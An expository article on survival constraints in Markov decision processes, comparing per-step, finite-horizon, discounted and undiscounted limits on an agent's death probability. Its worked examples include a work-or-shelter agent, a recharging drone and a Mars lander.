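# Survival constraints and eventual death: how the discount factor and the time horizon decide what an agent may risk

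## What a survival constraint is and four ways to write one

A survival constraint is a limit on the probability that an agent reaches a state from which it can never act again. The agent may be a drone that can run out of charge in mid-air, or a firm that can go bankrupt. Most useful actions carry some danger, so the agent's designers allow a small probability of destruction. They must also specify how to count that probability, for example per hour or over all time. An agent that obeys a limit of one in a hundred per hour for long enough can still be almost certain to perish, while the same limit over all time keeps its total risk at or below one in a hundred.

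Control engineers, operations researchers and reinforcement learning researchers all study limits of this kind. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The three fields mostly use the same model.

### The model, and what counts as death

The model is the Markov decision process. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor (discussed below), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent chooses an action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history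 so far, and it may choose at random.

The paper's worked example is abstract, with three states and two actions, but it can be read as a machine that is in service, wrecked or retired. While the machine is in service, the agent can run it or retire it. Running it earns a reward of 1 and wrecks it with probability 1/2; otherwise it stays in service. Retiring it earns nothing and is permanent.

The wrecked state is the terminal state, or death. The agent cannot leave it and can no longer act. Retirement is also permanent, but it does not count as death because the machine is intact. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) likewise distinguishes error states from other states where a task may end, such as a goal.

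Write T for the time of death, meaning the step, counted from 1, at which the agent enters the terminal state. If it never does, T is infinite. The hazard at step t is the probability of dying at that step, given survival so far:

$$h_t = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

To survive n steps the agent has to escape each hazard in turn, so

$$P(T > n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

A machine that the agent runs at every step faces a hazard of 1/2 each time. Its chance of lasting n steps is (1/2)^n, which approaches 0 as n grows, so its eventual death probability, P(T < ∞), is 1. If the agent runs it once and then retires it, the eventual death probability is 1/2, because the hazard is zero after the first step.

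### Turning a probability into a sum

Methods for planning in a Markov decision process work with the expected total of a reward or cost added up over steps. The probability of ever dying does not look like such a total, so a simple workaround is to give death a huge negative reward and let the agent maximise as usual. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then doesn't know how large the risk is. They also find it inappropriate to count an explosion that could kill people in the same total as a plant's yield.

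Their alternative is a second account, which holds only the risk. The agent pays a cost of 1 when it dies and 0 at every other moment. Death happens at most once, so the lifetime total is either 1 or 0, and the expected value of a quantity that can only be 1 or 0 is simply the probability that it is 1. In symbols, with **1**{·} equal to 1 when the event in the braces happens and 0 otherwise,

$$P(T<\infty) = E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\{T=t\}\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} P(T=t).$$

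The probability of eventual death equals the expected number of entries into the terminal state. For the machine that never rests, that number is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

A survival constraint has to count entry into an unsafe state, not every step spent there. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes a common formulation that counts the steps an agent spends in unsafe states. A dead agent stays in the terminal state, so this count keeps rising after death. According to the survey, the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. Capping the expected number of visits therefore also caps that probability, but it can be far too strict.

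Some bad events can recur, such as a temperature leaving its allowed range. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) handles this by adding a memory variable to the state. The variable starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation, which is when the penalty is applied. The first violation therefore counts as death in the calculation, even if the physical system keeps running.

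*Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) applies the identity to a drone that visits a series of points and can meet a ground vehicle to recharge. Wind and weight make the drone's energy use uncertain. The planner counts entering the out-of-charge state as 1, caps the expected total, and uses a standard linear-programming solver. With the cap at 0.1, the drone ran out of charge in 9.7% of 5,000 simulated missions.

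### Four ways to write the limit

A chance constraint requires that the probability of a bad event not exceed a limit, the tolerance δ. Every survival constraint below is a chance constraint on death or a close variant of one. They differ in which deaths they count and how heavily they weight them.

The **per-step constraint** caps the hazard at each step:

$$h_t \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t.$$

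Cordiano and colleagues call this type "individual" or "stagewise". It requires that, given the current state, the next state be acceptable with at least a certain probability. A similar-looking rule in the survey by Wachi and colleagues caps the expected cost at each step, averaged over all runs. Applied to the cost of dying, that rule limits P(T = t), which is the hazard multiplied by the chance of having lived that long. Unlike the first rule, it therefore allows a higher hazard as fewer runs survive.

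The **finite-horizon constraint** caps the probability of dying within the first N steps:

$$P(T \le N) \le \delta.$$

A cumulative, joint or mission-wide constraint limits the probability that the agent fails at any point in a fixed planning period. Failures after the period ends don't count. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses this form and calls the limit a "risk budget". Geibel and Wysotzki apply it to a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the liquid level and the concentrations must all stay within their ranges for N steps with at least a chosen probability.

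The **discounted constraint** gives later deaths less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

$$E[\gamma^{T-1}] \le \delta,$$

where an agent that never dies contributes 0. Death at step 1 counts in full, death at step 2 counts γ, death at step 3 counts γ², and so on. The left-hand side is the discounted death probability. Geibel and Wysotzki define nearly the same quantity as "discounted risk", except that their discounting starts one step earlier and so multiplies everything by one more γ. They point out that it can never exceed the undiscounted risk, since discounting only shrinks the terms of the sum.

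Last comes the **undiscounted infinite-horizon constraint**, which caps the eventual death probability itself:

$$P(T < \infty) \le \delta.$$

Brázdil and colleagues and Cordiano and colleagues both combine it with a discounted reward or running cost. The objective is then discounted but the constraint is not, so a gain a thousand steps away may add almost nothing to the objective, while a death a thousand steps away uses up as much of the tolerance as a death today. Cordiano and colleagues note that this mismatch can make the best policy change with time, and they add a variable that stores the current value of the discount for the planner to use.

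### The discount factor as a clock

The discount factor γ ordinarily applies to rewards. In the standard account, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the agent maximises a sum in which a reward k steps later has weight γ^k. A γ near zero makes the agent short-sighted, while a γ near one makes it give distant rewards substantial weight. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends.

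The reason for discounting death is less obvious. Geibel and Wysotzki did it for a technical reason: their learning algorithm can oscillate when it discounts reward but not risk. Using the same discount factor for both restores a guarantee of convergence for a finite process and a fixed weighting of the two. They suggest that one might still use the undiscounted risk to check the limit. On this account, discounting risk is a computational convenience and does not imply that later deaths matter less.

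There is a reading that gives it real content. Suppose a clock runs beside the agent and, after each step, stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. A death at step T comes before the clock stops only if the clock kept going after each of the T−1 earlier steps, and the probability of that is γ^(T−1). Averaging over the possible times of death gives

$$E[\gamma^{T-1}] = P(\text{the agent dies before the clock stops}).$$

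Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, apply this calculation to a desirable event, arrival at a target. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from the clock and require a minimum probability of surviving until it stops. They state that this constraint averages survival over a random period and does not guarantee safety at every moment. They also warn that "failure" in their model is an event the designer constructs from violation signals and need not be a physical breakdown.

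*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a control-theory paper, treats the clock as the lifetime of an industrial process. Its example is a plant with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. The clock stops after 1/(1−γ) steps on average. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes the discounted setting as a finite-horizon problem with a random end, and notes that people often mistake it for an infinite-horizon one.

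If the stopping of the clock represents a real event, such as the owners closing the plant, no death could happen after it, so the discounted constraint leaves nothing out. If γ is only a setting in an algorithm, the agent continues to exist after the imaginary clock stops, and the constraint doesn't count a death after that point. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds that a constant γ describes an ending that comes from outside, and may be inaccurate where the ending depends on the agent's states or actions. Death usually does depend on them, so the model needs to represent the clock and the terminal state separately.

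As γ approaches 1, the discounted death probability under a fixed policy tends to the eventual death probability. A proof in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an AI safety paper about whether an agent can still reach a given state, carries over directly. In any run where death happens at a finite time, its discounted weight tends to 1, and in any run where it never happens, the weight stays at 0. Uncertainty about the stopping rate has a related effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that if the planner holds a gamma-distributed belief about that rate, the weight on an event at time t becomes (β/(β+t))^α, where α and β describe the belief. This weight eventually falls more slowly than it would under any fixed γ, so very late deaths keep more of their weight.

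### Permitted, optimal, achievable

Three questions about any survival constraint are easy to confuse: whether it permits a policy under which the agent is certain to die, whether the best policy it permits is one of these, and whether any policy can satisfy it.

Whether certain death is permitted depends on the constraint and on what the available actions can do, not on the rewards. An undiscounted infinite-horizon constraint with δ below 1 forbids it by definition. The per-step, finite-horizon and discounted forms may permit it, depending on what the available actions can do.

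The best policy also depends on the rewards. Wachi and colleagues use separate notation for the set of feasible policies and for the policy in that set that earns the most. In the machine example, with Brázdil and colleagues' tolerance of 0.6 and no discounting of death, retiring at once is feasible because it carries no risk, but it earns nothing. The most profitable policy runs the machine once and, if it is still intact, runs it again with probability 0.4 before retiring it. The death probability is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6, which is the whole tolerance. The second run is randomized because always making it would exceed the tolerance and never making it would leave some unused.

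Shi and colleagues' drone also fails about as often as its constraint allows, though the constraint doesn't require it to. At a tolerance of 0.2 it failed in 20.1% of simulated missions, and at 0.5 in 49.7%, yet the average time of the missions it completed fell by only 14 seconds, from 10,418 to 10,404. The drone probably fails this often because the planner minimises total travel time and adds no time for failure, so a drone that crashes stops adding to the total.

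An optimal policy may not exist. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) studies agents that must reach a target with the highest possible undiscounted probability, at the least discounted cost. Suppose that waiting has zero cost and the final move has a cost of 1. Each extra step of delay lowers the move's discounted cost, but an agent that delays forever never reaches the target, so for every policy that meets the constraint there is a better one. In such cases, we can only ask what nearly optimal policies do.

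Geibel and Wysotzki note that the feasible set may be empty, meaning that no policy satisfies the constraint. Without the option to retire, for example, the machine eventually dies with probability 1 under every policy. In such cases, Brázdil and colleagues say the agent should choose the highest-reward policy among those that minimise its risk. For limits over unlimited time, Cordiano and colleagues state that the probability of the first violation falling at step t must shrink towards zero as t grows, fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay within the tolerance.

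## An agent that can work at a risk or shelter safely

At every step, an agent can either work, which earns a reward of 1 and kills it with probability 0.0001, or shelter, which earns nothing and carries no risk. It might be an inspection robot that can go out or stay in its dock. The agent collects the reward for a step of work even if that step kills it, and the two options never change. The tolerance δ is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

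Under constant work, the policy of working at every step, an agent survives n steps with probability 0.9999^n. That probability falls to one half after about 6,900 steps and keeps falling towards zero, so the agent is certain to die eventually. On average, the agent dies after 1/0.0001 = 10,000 steps.

### What each limit allows

Suppose the designer caps the hazard at 0.0001 per step. An agent that always works meets this constraint exactly at every step. The hazard doesn't depend on how long the agent has already worked, so the constraint never becomes tighter.

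The averaged rule from the survey by Wachi and colleagues, which caps P(T = t), also allows constant work. If the agent had more dangerous actions as well, this rule would be much looser than a cap on the hazard. An agent that used the full allowance of 0.0001 at every step would be dead in half of all runs after 5,000 steps, so the rule would then allow the survivors a hazard of 0.0002. At step 10,000 the permitted hazard would reach 1.

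A finite-horizon constraint over 1,000 steps also allows constant work, since the probability of dying in that time is 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095. Over 10,000 steps, constant work has a death probability of about 0.63, so the agent would have to shelter most of the time. Once this or any other finite horizon has passed, however, the agent could work constantly until it died.

For the discounted constraint, the agent's chance of dying at step t is 0.0001 × 0.9999^(t−1), and the weight on that death is γ^(t−1). The sum over all steps is a geometric series:

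$$E[\gamma^{T-1}] = \frac{0.0001}{1-0.9999\,\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99 this is 0.0099, and with γ = 0.999 it is 0.091. Both are below 0.1, so with either discount factor the limit allows a policy under which the agent is certain to die. With γ = 0.9999 the value is 0.50, and the limit forbids constant work. The imaginary clock from the previous section explains the difference. At γ = 0.99 the clock runs for 100 steps on average, and few agents die that soon. At γ = 0.9999 the clock is as likely to stop at any step as the agent is to die, so death comes first about half the time. Chatterjee and colleagues, who want their agent to reach a target, warn that a small discount factor can leave too little time for the event of interest to happen. Here that event is death, so a small discount factor makes a dangerous policy look safe.

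The undiscounted infinite-horizon constraint rules out constant work, however small the hazard. The agent needs 0.9999^n ≥ 0.9, which allows n = 1,053 steps of work in its whole life. It can do them all at once or spread them over a million years, since sheltering carries no risk. Once it has used all 1,053 steps, it has to shelter forever.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, distinguish this demand from a weaker one. Their definition requires the whole path to stay in a safe set with probability 1−δ, whereas an earlier definition only required the agent to be in the set with that probability at each separate moment. The two definitions can differ when an agent can leave the set and return. They are equivalent when leaving the set means death, because an agent alive at step t was also alive at every earlier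 step.

### How much tolerance is left after a step survived

To obey a limit on its whole future, the agent has to know how much of the tolerance remains. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, a planning algorithm for missions that end at the first failure, supply the recursion from which the rule follows. The probability of future failure is the probability of failing now, plus the probability of getting through this step and failing later. If the present hazard is h, and R is the probability that a survivor of this step dies at some later time, then

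$$P(T<\infty) = h + (1-h)R \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \le \frac{\delta-h}{1-h}.$$

The right-hand side is the remaining risk budget. Among 10,000 copies of the agent, a tolerance of 0.1 allows 1,000 to die. The first step of work kills one copy on average, which leaves 999 permitted deaths among 9,999 survivors, or 0.09991 each. Dividing by 1−h raises the budget slightly because fewer copies share it, but as long as δ is below 1, this increase is smaller than the reduction from subtracting h.

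After n survived steps of work, the budget is 1 − 0.9/0.9999^n. That is 0.054 after 500 steps and 0.000055 after 1,053. Another step of work would use 0.0001, which is more than the agent has left, but it could use up the remainder by working once more with probability 0.55.

The agent must remember this number because its surroundings look the same at step 1,060 as at step 1, yet it has to act differently. If it forgot its past and made a new plan at every step with a tolerance of 0.1, each plan would satisfy the undiscounted limit and allow one more step of work, so the agent would keep working until it died.

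Chance makes the risk budget harder to track, because the agent may divide it unevenly between possible futures. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) covers agents that cannot observe their own state exactly, and it uses the same fraction, (δ−h)/(1−h), to bound the average risk across the observations the agent might make next. The risk allowed after any one observation is whatever remains after accounting for the others. The paper uses this bound only as a necessary condition, and notes that an action can satisfy it and still violate the constraint.

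In the work-or-shelter example, an agent can divide its risk unevenly across runs. Suppose it draws a random number once, at the start, and works constantly with probability 0.1 or otherwise shelters forever. Its eventual death probability is exactly 0.1, so even the undiscounted limit allows this policy, although an agent that draws constant work is then certain to die eventually. The cap of 1,053 working steps therefore applies only to agents that follow a fixed schedule. Across all policies, the expected number of working steps can't exceed 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. A fixed schedule of 1,053 steps meets this bound because some runs end early.

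Ayton and Williams restrict themselves to policies without deliberate randomness, partly because people find them easier to interpret and repeat. They also avoid dividing the budget between futures, since that forces a planner to consider all branches at once. They impose a separate condition on each history in which the agent survives. If S is the product of the survival probabilities along the history, the condition for a constant tolerance is

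$$\frac{1-S}{S} \le \delta.$$

Any policy that meets the condition in every such history also meets the overall limit, but the agent gets less work done. In this example, the condition requires 0.9999^n ≥ 1/1.1, which allows 953 steps, 100 fewer than the limit itself allows. In the paper's experiments, planning was much faster and the loss of reward averaged a few percent.

Discounting changes the budget rule in one place. A survivor's later death lies one step further off than it would if the count began again now, so it carries an extra factor of γ:

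$$h + (1-h)\,\gamma R_\gamma \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_\gamma \le \frac{\delta-h}{\gamma(1-h)}.$$

Here R_γ is the discounted probability of death that an agent faces if it survives the current step. Dividing by γ enlarges the budget after every step. If the agent shelters, h is zero and the budget rises from δ to δ/γ.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use nearly the same update for an agent with a discounted allowance of safety cost. They subtract the cost the agent has just incurred and divide the rest by γ. They don't divide by a survival probability, because they subtract the cost that actually occurs in each run and require every run to stay within the allowance. Their paper has two versions of the remaining allowance. The version in the units of the first step can only fall, but the version in the units of the present step, which the agent needs when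 choosing an action, can rise.

A designer can also top up the budget explicitly. The planner in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) subtracts the risk of each action and then adds a fixed amount before the next one, so the total risk it may take grows in proportion to time. If the budget runs too low, the planner switches to a contingency plan guaranteed to reach a safe set without exceeding the budget. With a top-up of 0.0001 per step, the agent in the example could work forever. The algorithm makes it clear that the total allowance has no ceiling, whereas the top-up in a discounted limit is implicit in the division by γ.

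### The hazard that a discounted limit allows forever

If the subtraction and the top-up cancel, the discounted budget stays level. Setting the new budget equal to the old one gives

$$\frac{\delta-h}{\gamma(1-h)} = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h^* = \frac{\delta(1-\gamma)}{1-\delta\gamma}.$$

An agent that faces the hazard h* at every step has the same budget after a million steps as it had at the start. It still eventually dies with probability 1, because h* is positive and never shrinks.

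With δ = 0.1, h* is about 0.0011 for γ = 0.99 and 0.00011 for γ = 0.999. Working has a hazard of 0.0001, which is below both limits, so both allow constant work. For γ = 0.9999, h* is only 0.0000111. The agent can still reach this hazard by working at random in 11.1% of the steps and sheltering in the rest, in which case it dies after about 90,000 steps on average. It can also follow a fixed schedule. If it works on every ninth step, starting with the ninth, its discounted death probability is just under 0.1, and it is still certain to die eventually.

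At γ = 0.9999, the clock is nine times as likely to stop at any step as the agent is to die. The agent therefore dies before the clock stops in one case out of ten, which is the tolerance, so it meets the limit. In the other nine cases the clock stops first, and the agent goes on taking the same risk, but the constraint no longer counts what happens.

This gap remains for every γ below 1 and every positive δ, because the formula always gives a positive h*. An agent that can mix work with shelter can produce any hazard between 0 and 0.0001, so the limit always permits some policy under which death is certain. This holds only if a small enough positive hazard is available. If the agent had no shelter and every action carried a hazard of at least 0.0001, no policy would satisfy the limit with γ = 0.9999 and δ = 0.1. If none of its actions carried any risk, it could not die under any permitted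 policy.

*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* uses the same algebra for an agent that is trying to reach a target rather than avoid death. At each step the agent makes the final move to the target with probability p, and that move costs 1. The discounted cost is p/(1−β(1−p)), where β is the discount factor. For any positive p the agent reaches the target with probability one, but a small enough p brings the cost as close to zero as one likes. Likewise, an agent can meet any positive limit on its discounted risk of death and still be certain to die eventually, if its chance of dying at each step is small enough.

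An agent that keeps its hazard below h* is allowed more risk after each step it survives. If it works at every step with γ = 0.99, its budget for discounted death probability starts at 0.1 and passes 1 after 237 steps. A discounted death probability can never exceed 1, so from then on the original constraint rules out nothing. The agent could deliberately enter the terminal state at its next step without violating it.

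The undiscounted budget has no such top-up, so it can never support a constant hazard above zero forever, only one that falls fast enough.

### What a discounted limit does guarantee

The discounted constraint still gives real protection for a while. A death within the first N steps has a weight of at least γ^(N−1), because the latest such death has exactly that weight. Hence

$$\gamma^{N-1}\,P(T\le N) \le E[\gamma^{T-1}] \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(T\le N) \le \frac{\delta}{\gamma^{N-1}}.$$

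For N = 1 the bound is δ. It grows by a factor of 1/γ with each further step and is useless once it reaches 1.

With a tolerance of δ = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the probability of dying is at most 0.027 within 100 steps and at most 0.20 within 300. The bound reaches 0.998 at step 459 and exceeds 1 at step 460, so from then on it no longer rules out certain death. If the agent also has a switch that is certain to destroy it, pressing the switch at step 460 has a discounted death probability of 0.99^459 ≈ 0.0099, which is below the tolerance. A designer who read the limit as "at most a one percent chance of death" would have approved an agent that destroys itself at step 460 in every run.

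Paternain and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for agents that learn under a discounted limit. Their limit counts all the discounted time outside a safe set, whereas here only the moment of death counts, but the factor of γ raised to the length of the period arises in the same way. They use it in reverse, so that the designer first chooses a period and a failure probability δ, then tightens the discounted limit enough to keep the chance of failure during that period to at most δ. The period can be any length, provided that sufficiently safe policies exist. They state that the result does not make the agent safe for all time.

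Tightening the limit can greatly reduce how much the agent works. If the designer wants at most a 0.1 probability of death in the first 1,000 steps and has to use γ = 0.99, the discounted tolerance must be 0.1 × 0.99^999, or about 0.0000044. Constant work has a discounted probability of death more than two thousand times higher, although its undiscounted probability of death in those 1,000 steps is only 0.095, which already meets the designer's aim. To stay within the tolerance, an agent working at a steady rate could work only about once in 2,300 steps. With γ = 0.999, the necessary tolerance is 0.037 and the steady rate rises to 38% of steps.

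The losses illustrate a general point in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), a study of humanoid robots and drones. The paper compares a limit on discounted cost with a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set during an episode of fixed length. With a suitable choice of cost, any agent that meets the discounted limit also meets the probability limit, but the converse does not hold. In the work-or-shelter example, the tightened discounted limit ensures survival over 1,000 steps but also excludes policies that would have achieved it.

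### Schedules that tie

The discounted limit permits certain death, but whether an agent chooses it depends on the reward. Suppose the agent maximises discounted reward, with γ = 0.9999 for both the reward and the constraint.

At any step, the probability of dying is 0.0001 times the probability that the agent is alive and working. Multiplying both sides by γ^(t−1) and adding up over all steps gives

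$$\text{discounted death} = 0.0001 \times \text{discounted work}.$$

This holds for every policy, however elaborate. Since the reward is 1 per step of work, discounted work is also the quantity the agent maximises. The tolerance of 0.1 therefore limits it to 1,000 units, and any schedule that delivers 1,000 units is optimal. Many do:

| Schedule | Discounted work | Eventual death probability | Expected steps of work, undiscounted |
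|---|---|---|---|
| Work for about 1,115 steps, then shelter forever | 1,000 | 0.106 | about 1,056 |
| Draw once: work constantly with probability 0.2, otherwise shelter forever | 1,000 | 0.2 | about 2,000 |
| Work in 11.1% of steps, at random, forever | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Shelter for about 16,100 steps, then work constantly | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The agent's objective gives the same value to a schedule that the agent survives nine times in ten and one that it never survives. The agent's choice between them depends on details such as the solver's starting point or the order in which the solver lists the actions. The last column shows that the tie comes from discounting. Without discounting, the schedules that end in certain death deliver almost ten times as much work as the one at the top, with a proportionately higher probability of death.

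*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* studies the general problem of maximising one discounted reward subject to limits on several others, and proves results on the existence and structure of optimal policies. The table shows why the existence of an optimal policy doesn't determine whether the agent dies: there are many optimal policies, and the agent dies under some but not others.

One might try to break the tie with a small wage for every step the agent is alive, whether it works or shelters. The wage makes no difference. If D is the discounted death probability, the agent's expected discounted lifetime is

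$$\frac{1-\gamma D}{1-\gamma},$$

and D is 0.1 for every schedule in the table. Each of them contains about 9,000 discounted steps of life. Milosevic and colleagues derive the corresponding fact for their own model, where adding a constant to the reward raises the objective in proportion to the probability of surviving until the clock stops. They use this as an incentive to survive, and it does favour a policy that survives the clock more often. The schedules in the table all survive it equally often. They differ in what happens afterwards, and neither the wage nor the constraint counts that.

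### Different discount factors for reward and death

The tie holds only if reward and death lose weight at the same rate. If γ_r is the discount factor on the reward and γ_c is the one in the constraint, a step of work at time t earns γ_r^(t−1) and uses 0.0001 × γ_c^(t−1) of the tolerance. The reward per unit of tolerance is therefore multiplied by γ_r/γ_c with each step of delay.

If γ_r is larger than γ_c, the agent earns more by waiting. Let γ_r be 0.9999 and γ_c be 0.9995. An agent that starts work at once can do 1,526 steps before it has to shelter for good, and it earns a discounted reward of about 1,315. An agent that shelters for the first 1,022 steps and then works until it dies earns about 4,514 under the same limit. By the time the second agent starts work, discounting has reduced the weight of the danger by two fifths but the weight of the reward by only a tenth. The limit permits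 certain death in this case, and the agent's objective favours it by a wide margin.

With the two factors exchanged, delay reduces the weight of reward more than the weight of death. The agent does best to work for about 1,115 steps and then shelter, which earns roughly 813. Working 11.1% of the time forever would earn 217, and the schedule that begins with 16,100 steps of shelter would earn about half a unit. The agent's probability of eventual death is now 0.106, although the limit still allows certain death.

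In the extreme case of this arrangement, the limit is undiscounted (γ_c = 1). If the reward is discounted at all, the agent then does its 1,053 steps of work first and shelters afterwards.

*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for the general case, in which the agent minimises one discounted cost subject to a limit on another with a different discount factor. Discount factors are harder to interpret as time scales in this case. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) shows that an objective which adds up several costs, each with its own discount factor, describes a process with partial information and not, in general, one with several time scales. A designer who picks a separate γ for reward and for death may therefore not get a single agent with two time scales.

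### Letting γ approach 1

Since the trouble comes from discounting, one might hope to remove it by choosing γ very close to 1. For any one policy this works, since its discounted death probability tends to its eventual death probability. Constant work shows how quickly:

| γ | Discounted death probability of constant work | Steady share of work allowed at δ = 0.1 | Average time of death at that share |
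|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | all steps | 10,000 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | all steps | 10,000 steps |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 11.1% | about 90,000 steps |
| 0.99999 | 0.91 | 1.11% | about 900,000 steps |
| 0.999999 | 0.99 | 0.111% | about 9 million steps |

The limit begins to rule out constant work at around γ = 0.9991, and by γ = 0.999999 the discounted value is almost equal to the true one. In each row, though, the limit still allows the agent to work some fixed share of the time forever, and an agent that does so will eventually die with probability 1. A higher γ makes this agent more cautious, so it lives longer before it dies.

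The two facts are compatible because they take the steps in a different order. The table's second column keeps to one policy while γ rises. The third column holds γ fixed and then looks for a policy that suits it. In symbols, for every policy π,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1} E_\pi[\gamma^{T-1}] = P_\pi(T<\infty),$$

whereas in the work-or-shelter example, for every γ below 1,

$$\max\{P_\pi(T<\infty) : E_\pi[\gamma^{T-1}] \le \delta\} = 1.$$

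At γ = 1 this maximum drops abruptly to δ.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* shows that, as γ approaches 1, the highest discounted probability any policy can achieve also tends to the highest undiscounted one. In the example, constant work achieves both, and the discounted probability rises to 1, as the result implies. The result does not cover the policies that stay within a tolerance, which change as γ changes.

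The order matters in practice because designers normally set γ before the agent has a policy. Someone checking whether an existing policy is safe can evaluate it at increasing values of γ and see what limit the result approaches. An optimiser given γ first can search for behaviour that takes risks slowly enough, or late enough, to satisfy the constraint at that value. A higher γ does delay the point at which death can be certain. By the bound δ/γ^(N−1), with δ = 0.1, the agent can't be certain to have died before about 2.3/(1−γ) steps, which is 23,000 steps for γ = 0.9999 and 2.3 million for γ = 0.999999.

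## A mission of fixed length, limited step by step or as a whole

A spacecraft landing on Mars has a clear last step, unlike the agent in the last section, which could go on working and sheltering forever. Within minutes the spacecraft is either intact on the ground or wrecked. A finite-horizon constraint, P(T ≤ N) ≤ δ, is the natural rule for such a mission, and people applied something like it by hand before planning software did. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ground operators did this for NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Before each spacecraft entered the atmosphere, they checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct the course. Nobody on Earth can help once the descent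 has begun. The Curiosity rover's descent in 2012 took 7 minutes, while a radio signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. The lander therefore needs a plan that already covers the errors that may occur on the way down.

### A landing under three tolerances

The simulated lander in the paper makes three corrections. The state is the point where it would touch down without further control. The first correction can move that point by up to 3,000 metres, the second by up to 20 and the last by up to 6. After each correction, a random error shifts the point, with three standard deviations equal to 500, 10 and 2 metres respectively. The map divides a two-kilometre square of real Martian terrain into four million cells. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counts as failure. The cost is the distance the rover must then drive to visit a set number of science targets.

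| Tolerance | Failure probability of the chosen plan | Expected drive | Where the lander first aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | near target D |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | near target E |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | near target E |

Making the risk tolerance a hundred times smaller lengthens the expected drive by less than 8 metres, because there is smoother ground near another target. *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (2026) also reports that a risk-aware search produced initial paths with about 97% less risk at a comparable control cost. Sometimes allowing more time can improve the result without accepting more risk. In a Moon landing with a tolerance of 10%, Ono and colleagues let the planner choose among transfer trajectories. Raising the time limit from 10 to 100 days allowed a steeper arrival,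 which shrank the area where the lander might come down and cut the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

The planner uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state, assuming all later actions are also the best. This requires an objective that is a sum over steps, which a hard limit on risk is not. So the algorithm adds a penalty λ for failure to the objective, finds the plan that minimizes the result and checks that plan's risk. It raises the penalty if the risk is above the tolerance and lowers it if the risk is below. It usually settles within 10 to 30 rounds.

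This reverses the penalty method that Geibel and Wysotzki objected to, because the designer chooses the risk and the algorithm finds the penalty. For the 1% tolerance, the algorithm found a penalty of about 725 metres of driving, so an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth taking only if it shortens the expected drive by more than about 73 centimetres.

### Three readings of a limit per step

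A designer may prefer to limit each step separately, since that is easier to handle than a limit on the whole mission. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, warn that a controller can meet its risk level at every step and still have a poor one over the mission. Whether this happens depends on what the designer caps. If death is terminal, "at most 0.0001 at every step" can mean three different things:

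| What the designer caps at 0.0001 | Highest death probability in 1,000 steps | Over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard: dying at step t, given survival so far | 0.095 | 1 |
| Dying exactly at step t, counted from the start | 0.1 | 1 |
| Being dead at step t, counted from the start | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

As the last section showed, a cap on the hazard and a cap on P(T = t) both permit eventual death.

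The cap on being dead is far stricter because the dead stay dead. Among many copies of the agent, the share that is dead can only grow:

$$P(T\le 1) \le P(T\le 2) \le \cdots, \qquad \lim_{t\to\infty} P(T\le t) = P(T<\infty).$$

This share stays at or below δ at every step exactly when its limit, the eventual death probability, is at or below δ. The rule is therefore equivalent to the undiscounted infinite-horizon constraint, although it looks like a limit on each step. Over a mission of N steps, only the condition at step N matters, so the rule is the same as a limit on the whole mission.

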